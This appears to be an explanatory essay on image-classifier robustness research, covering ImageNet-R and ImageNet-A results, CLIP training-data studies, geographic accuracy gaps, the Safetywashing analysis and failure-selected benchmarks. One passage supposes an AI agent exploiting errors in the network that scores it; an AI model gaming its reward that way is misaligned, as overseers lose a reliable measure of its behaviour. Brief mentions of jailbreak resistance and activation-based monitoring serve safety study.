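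DeepAugment was not clearly the best method for renditions either. The most accurate model without extra training data was a network trained with AdvProp, which scored 57.8%, against 52.1% for ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix. The comparison is uneven because the AdvProp network had higher ordinary accuracy. AdvProp is a form of adversarial training, although the ordinary form had made ResNet-50 worse. One other adversarially trained model, with added layers to suppress noise, improved on both robustness measures.

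### Texture bias and missing training pictures

Hendrycks and colleagues took the ImageNet-R results as support for the texture-bias hypothesis, because standard networks fail on pictures with unusual textures and augmentations that distort textures reduce the failures. Style transfer, which targets texture directly, cut the error by 5.4 points even though it slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. The evidence is indirect, because a cartoon also changes an object's proportions and background, and using a larger network cut the error by 5.2 points without any attempt to change which features it relied on. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that texture could not explain the storefront results.

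A simpler explanation is that ImageNet contains hardly any renditions to learn from. Their own pretraining results suggest this. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered the error on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points, and they concluded that pretraining hardly helps. But pretraining ResNeXt-101 on about a billion Instagram pictures cut its error from 57.5% to 24.2%. (The paper's text gives the improvement as 37.5 points, but the difference is 33.3.) They set this result aside because Instagram contains many artistic renditions, so ImageNet-R might not be a distribution shift for that model.

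"The Many Faces of Robustness" claims in its abstract that DeepAugment, combined with other augmentation, outperforms a model with 1,000 times more labelled data, which was pretrained on Instagram images. This is true on ImageNet-C, where ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix had a mean corruption error of 44.5, against 51.7 for the Instagram model. But on ImageNet-R, the Instagram model made about half as many errors as the augmented one.

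CLIP's results raised the same question on a larger scale. CLIP was trained on pictures from all over the internet, and its ViT-L/14 version scores 88.9% on ImageNet-R, compared with 36.1% for ResNet-50. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP scores well because its training data included the test pictures or close copies of them. They started with about 200 million captioned pictures from LAION, a public collection, and added ImageNet. For each ImageNet-R picture, they deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to it than any picture in ImageNet's training set is. This removed 5.7 million pictures and left a training set no closer to ImageNet-R than ImageNet is.

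A small version of CLIP retrained on the remaining data scored 69.5% on ImageNet-R, down from 72.9%. Deleting the close matches for six test sets lowered the score to 67.9%. Another model, retrained without the close matches for ImageNet-Sketch, scored 44.8% on that test, compared with the roughly 14% expected of a network trained on ImageNet with the same ordinary accuracy. Close copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. However, the method deleted sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch but left sketches of other animals and objects in the training data.

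The group's next experiment removed the whole style from the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand and trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions. They found that at least 11 million renditions had survived the 2023 deletions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million pictures that were clearly photographs and compared it with a CLIP model trained on a random LAION sample of the same size.

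| Training pictures (57 million each) | Average accuracy on five photograph tests | Average accuracy on seven rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.88% | 21.98% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.62% | 40.66% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by almost half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that much of CLIP's apparent robustness to renditions comes from training on them, which contradicts a common reading of the 2023 paper. The models were small and the training set was a fraction of CLIP's, but the relative loss was about the same at every training set size from 4 million to 57 million pictures. Training on more photographs helped somewhat by reducing the number of renditions a model needed to reach a given accuracy.

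The experiment also bears on texture bias, because they defined renditions mainly by their flat or simplified textures. A model trained on tens of millions of captioned photographs still did badly when fine texture was missing, so neither captions nor far more photographs fix the weakness. The result also supports the decision to set the Instagram model aside. Once a classifier has been trained on drawings, ImageNet-R no longer tests how it handles an unfamiliar style, though such training is a good solution for a user who needs it to recognise drawings.

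### Renditions, distortions and geography in newer models

Newer models classify most of ImageNet-R correctly. In the label check by Volkov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g both chose the given label for about 21,500 of the 30,000 pictures, so each model scores at least about 72%, and probably more, since each may be right on pictures where the other is wrong.

They also measured renditions more directly, using 410 pictures of toys, drawings and similar renditions in ImageNet's test set. All ten models they tested were less accurate on these than on single-label pictures in general. EfficientNetV2, which learned from fixed class labels, lost the most, falling from 88.8% to 79.0%. SigLIP2-g lost 3.8 points, GPT-5.4 lost 2.3, and Qwen3-VL, which like GPT-5.4 answers questions about pictures, lost 1.3. With 410 pictures, chance can move a score by about 4 points, so the smallest losses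 might be due to chance. These renditions may also be milder than those in ImageNet-R, because annotators who were supposed to exclude them had let them through.

Robustness to altered images has not become a single property either. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests how well models that accept both images and text answer questions about pictures altered in 49 ways. On a general test of visual understanding, severe darkening lowered the scores of nine models by an average of 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 severe corruptions did. Scores held up well under heavy noise and compression but not under small spatial distortions, so an average over all corruptions would hide the weakness.

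The storefront result has held up best in later tests. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models on household objects photographed around the world. For each point gained on ImageNet, models gained 1.50 points on ImageNet-R but only 0.53 on DollarStreet, a set of 38,000 pictures from 54 countries. Some of that difference may be due to renditions in web training data. The gap between regions is harder to explain away. ResNets were on average 14.5 points less accurate on DollarStreet's African pictures than on its European ones, and the best CLIP model was 17.0 points less accurate.

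Augmentation again did little to narrow the gaps. AugMix reduced a ResNet-50's DollarStreet gap from 15.2 to 14.2 points. A model listed as "Deep AugMix", presumably DeepAugment with AugMix, reduced it to 13.5 points but slightly widened the gap on GeoDE, another geographic dataset.

Training on pictures from the regions concerned worked much better. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, using DollarStreet's training pictures, and the regional gap on the test pictures fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. Accuracy rose from 23% to 77%, and some of that rise may come from learning how DollarStreet names its categories. But accuracy also rose on GeoDE, which the model had not trained on, from 65% to 77%, and the regional gap there fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points.

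## Whether robustness to unusual inputs is a safety problem

The argument that robustness to unusual inputs is a safety problem rests on four claims: deployed systems meet inputs unlike their training data, some of the resulting failures are grave, greater general ability does not remove those failures, and benchmarks such as ImageNet-A measure the failures that remain. The first two claims are easy to defend, but the last two are harder, and some of the best evidence against them comes from ImageNet-A's creators.

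In *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), Steven Basart, a co-author of both papers, named driving and medical diagnosis as uses where people must be able to rely on a model. Detecting unfamiliar inputs also matters in these uses, because a robot could then hand control to an operator, and a diagnostic system could refer the case to a doctor.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) notes that a stop sign can be tilted, partly hidden or made of lights, and that a car should ignore one on a shirt or one held upside down by a traffic officer. Each case is rare, but a mistake can kill someone. The paper also cites the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to odd prices and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. The crash is evidence about automated systems in general more than about neural networks.

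They argue that more data does not solve the problem, because driving systems trained on petabytes of road data still failed in unusual situations. Those systems did still fail in 2021, but that doesn't show that larger models would keep failing.

### The 2021 research agenda

Hendrycks wrote "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, but not Song. It lists robustness, to both rare events and attackers, as one of four areas of safety research. The others are monitoring, alignment (giving systems the right goals) and systemic safety, which includes the security of surrounding computers.

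The agenda cites both papers with Song. In its discussion of rare events, it lists "The Many Faces of Robustness" among existing benchmarks and calls for harsher ones. It cites "Natural Adversarial Examples" twice in its discussion of attackers, first for the idea that systems built to withstand the worst an attacker can do may also withstand bad luck, and then for research on detecting adversarial anomalies, the task ImageNet-O tests.

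Training against small perturbations, the narrowest form of this work, generally hasn't helped on ImageNet-A. But Hendrycks and colleagues, like Gilmer in 2018, wanted researchers to look beyond them, because attackers can make larger changes. Malware, for example, only has to get past the detector. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted tests that are hard even for people, because the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 showed how badly groups of people handle rare events. ImageNet-A cannot be such a test, since it contains only pictures that people can recognise.

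One of their reasons for studying robustness is that an AI agent can learn to exploit errors in the network that scores it, even without bad luck or a hostile person. Suppose developers train one network to score how well an agent's actions serve human wishes, then train the agent to get high scores. This training searches for high-scoring actions, so it will tend to find ones that the scoring network overrates, much as an attacker's search finds pictures that a classifier mislabels. A more capable agent would presumably search better, so this problem could grow with general ability.

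They also rated each research problem from one to three for importance, neglect and tractability. Robustness to rare events got two on all three. Robustness to attackers got only one for neglect, because it was already among the most studied topics in the field. Anomaly detection got three for both importance and tractability. By this rough rating, ImageNet-O's task deserved more effort than ImageNet-A's.

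### Whether ImageNet-A measures anything besides general ability

Three years later, a team led from the Center for AI Safety checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The title of their paper, *Safetywashing*, refers to presenting gains in ability as progress in safety. Hendrycks contributed the idea and made the major decisions about the paper's framing.

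To give each language model a capabilities score, they put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability into a table B and rescale each column to mean 0 and variance 1. They then find the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighting of the tests along which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is its weighted total, (B · PC₁)_i. This score captures about 71% of the variation among the chat models. For image classifiers, they use ImageNet accuracy as the capabilities score.

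The last step is to rank the models by general ability and by the safety benchmark, and to compute the rank correlation between the two. If there are no ties, this is

r = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks and n is the number of models. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed rankings give −100%. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests.

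ImageNet-A's capabilities correlation is 97.9%. Among the 63 models, a model's rank on ImageNet-A typically differs from its rank on general capabilities by about four places. The correlation is −41.8% for accuracy under a gradient-based attack with ε = 8/255. Ren and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-A may have captured something distinct in earlier models, but that it is now "largely indistinguishable from overall model performance". They advise safety researchers to leave such problems to the field's general progress and to work on problems that larger models will still have. The later rise in ImageNet-A scores supports this advice.

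The correlation would be the same if every model's score were halved, so it doesn't measure how many failures remain or how much harm they do. Models trained on captions can also fall far outside the pattern. CLIP did much better on ImageNet-A than a ResNet-50 with almost the same ordinary accuracy, and the list of 63 includes only one CLIP model.

The two figures for vision also come from different models. The appendix lists 63 standard models for ImageNet-A and 64 models for the attack, and the lists share only the plain ResNet-50. Of the 64, 52 are versions of four ResNets, and these versions differ mainly in the perturbations they were trained against. Stronger adversarial training usually raises resistance to attack and lowers ordinary accuracy, so a list like this could produce a negative correlation even if capable models were no easier to attack than weak ones. The −41.8% correlation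 shows that ordinary accuracy does not come with resistance to attack, but it does not show that greater ability makes models more vulnerable.

The language results are a fairer comparison, because Ren and colleagues ran the same set of chat models on each benchmark. Scores on ANLI, a reasoning test built from examples that fooled the best models of the time, have an 81.5% correlation with general ability. For resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, the correlations are between −28% and −43%. In both vision and language, models with greater general ability tended to do better on fixed sets of examples that had fooled earlier models, but not at resisting an active attacker.

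"Safetywashing" nevertheless cites "The Many Faces of Robustness" as work that improved robustness without necessarily raising general ability. The two judgements are compatible because one concerns a benchmark and the other a training method. Ren and colleagues compare different models on ImageNet-A, where the more accurate models do better. Training a single model with DeepAugment and AugMix improved its results on ImageNet-R but not on ordinary pictures. A training method can therefore improve robustness without improving ordinary accuracy, even if robustness scores mostly follow ability across models.

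One remedy could be to judge methods only by such comparisons within a single model. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would follow this rule. Their example is ImageNet-C, for which Hendrycks and Dietterich had proposed a relative measure that adjusts for a model's ordinary accuracy. Later work returned to measures that reward general ability.

Not every natural shift follows ImageNet-A's pattern. In the study by Richards and colleagues, the best CLIP model had a larger accuracy gap between household pictures from Europe and Africa than the average ResNet did. This gap persisted despite a large gain in general ability, so it is a better candidate for a safety benchmark than ImageNet-A by Ren and colleagues' own criterion.

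### Knowing when an answer is unreliable

An error does less harm if the model's confidence is low enough to warn its user. Whether this kind of calibration improves with accuracy depends on how researchers measure it. Let c be a model's confidence and a(c) the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. The Brier score, a common measure, is roughly the sum of two terms:

E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))].

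The first term is the calibration error. The second approaches zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, however well or badly calibrated the model is. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score on ImageNet has a 98.5% correlation with accuracy, while the correlation for calibration error alone is only 15.2%. More accurate classifiers are therefore not reliably better calibrated. These figures are for ordinary images, and the team did not study anomaly detection, so the results don't show whether models have improved on ImageNet-O for any reason besides general ability.

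### Song's emphasis on attackers

In her December 2023 talk, Song based her own case for robustness on attackers, who she said follow every new technology closely and sometimes lead its development. They have more incentive to attack as AI controls more systems, and misuse becomes more harmful as AI becomes more capable. A safety mechanism therefore has to work while someone is trying to defeat it. She said researchers had made tremendous progress on attacks but extremely slow progress on defences, and that no effective general defence existed.

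Song drew part of her evidence from *DecodingTrust* (2023), a set of tests for language models that she and Hendrycks wrote with a large team. It covers eight aspects of trustworthiness, including privacy, fairness and robustness, under both ordinary and hostile conditions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 under ordinary conditions but could be more vulnerable under attack. Song suggested that this might be because GPT-4 is better at following instructions, including an attacker's. If so, an ability that makes a model more useful also makes it easier to misuse. These results support treating robustness as a separate safety problem more strongly than the ImageNet-A results do, though they compare only two models, both now old.

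Song and Hendrycks also worked on defences. With five colleagues, they developed PixMix (2022), a data augmentation method that blends training pictures with fractals and other intricate images. Ren and colleagues count both PixMix and "The Many Faces of Robustness" as progress in safety that did not depend on greater general ability. Song presented representation engineering, a project that Hendrycks led, as a partial answer to the shortage of defences. Researchers look for directions in a language model's internal activations that indicate whether it is being honest, and use them to monitor or steer the model. Such a monitor might catch an attack of a kind that the model's training did not cover.

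Song's later project, which Open Philanthropy recommended for funding in 2025, also focuses on attackers. It measures how well AI systems can carry out cyber-attacks, whereas her earlier work measured how vulnerable AI systems were to attack.

### Easy questions in 2026

Models much more capable than GPT-4 still make mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four closely related versions, so the exam can measure whether a model is consistently right.

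The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right across repeated tries and related versions, their average fell to 85.8%. Repetition alone explains some of this drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). But these small risks also add up for a user who relies on a system all day, and a single-try score doesn't show that.

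Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. High scores on ImageNet-A therefore don't mean models now see as reliably as people do. Naming the main object in a photograph was only one of the tasks that were easy for people and hard for models.

The exam supports only a modest form of the claim that some failures persist as models become more capable. Consistency scores for 12 of the models, including some cheaper and faster versions, ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The more capable models are probably also more consistent, in which case the exam would have a high capabilities correlation too. Miscounting mugs is harmless in itself, so the results matter for safety only if models are similarly inconsistent in consequential work. Kelly and colleagues did not test this because they limited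 the exam to single questions without tools.

### Tests built from models' failures

Humanity's First Exam also resembles ImageNet-A in how its makers chose the questions. They kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This filter is much looser than ImageNet-A's, which is one reason good models can score 97%. Google is also running a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for finding more failures, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

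Hendrycks and colleagues took adversarial filtration from language research and described their paper as the first to use it for collecting images. Unlike the earlier language datasets, which removed only the easiest examples, ImageNet-A kept only the hardest. Mistakes on ImageNet-A also reliably carried over from one model to a weaker one, which was a real finding because mistakes on the language datasets had not reliably done so.

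The best-known later test of this type is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions from Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, with Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium. They introduced it because models were scoring above 90% on older tests (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). Its makers tried every question on leading models and rejected those that a model answered correctly, according to the University of Sydney (2026). This selection partly explains the low scores at its release, as selection did for ImageNet-A. Google's Gemini 3, since superseded, reached 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

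Hendrycks worked on both ImageNet-A and this method, but their resemblance alone doesn't show that one influenced the other. Other teams select questions in the same way. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business judgement, excluded any question on which Claude Haiku 4.5 met more than 60% of the grading criteria on average over five attempts.

Choosing test items that models fail also tends to let in questions with wrong official answers, as it let wrong labels into ImageNet-A. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The sample was limited to text questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the rate for the whole exam may differ. A model that reasoned perfectly would lose about 16% of the marks on questions like these.
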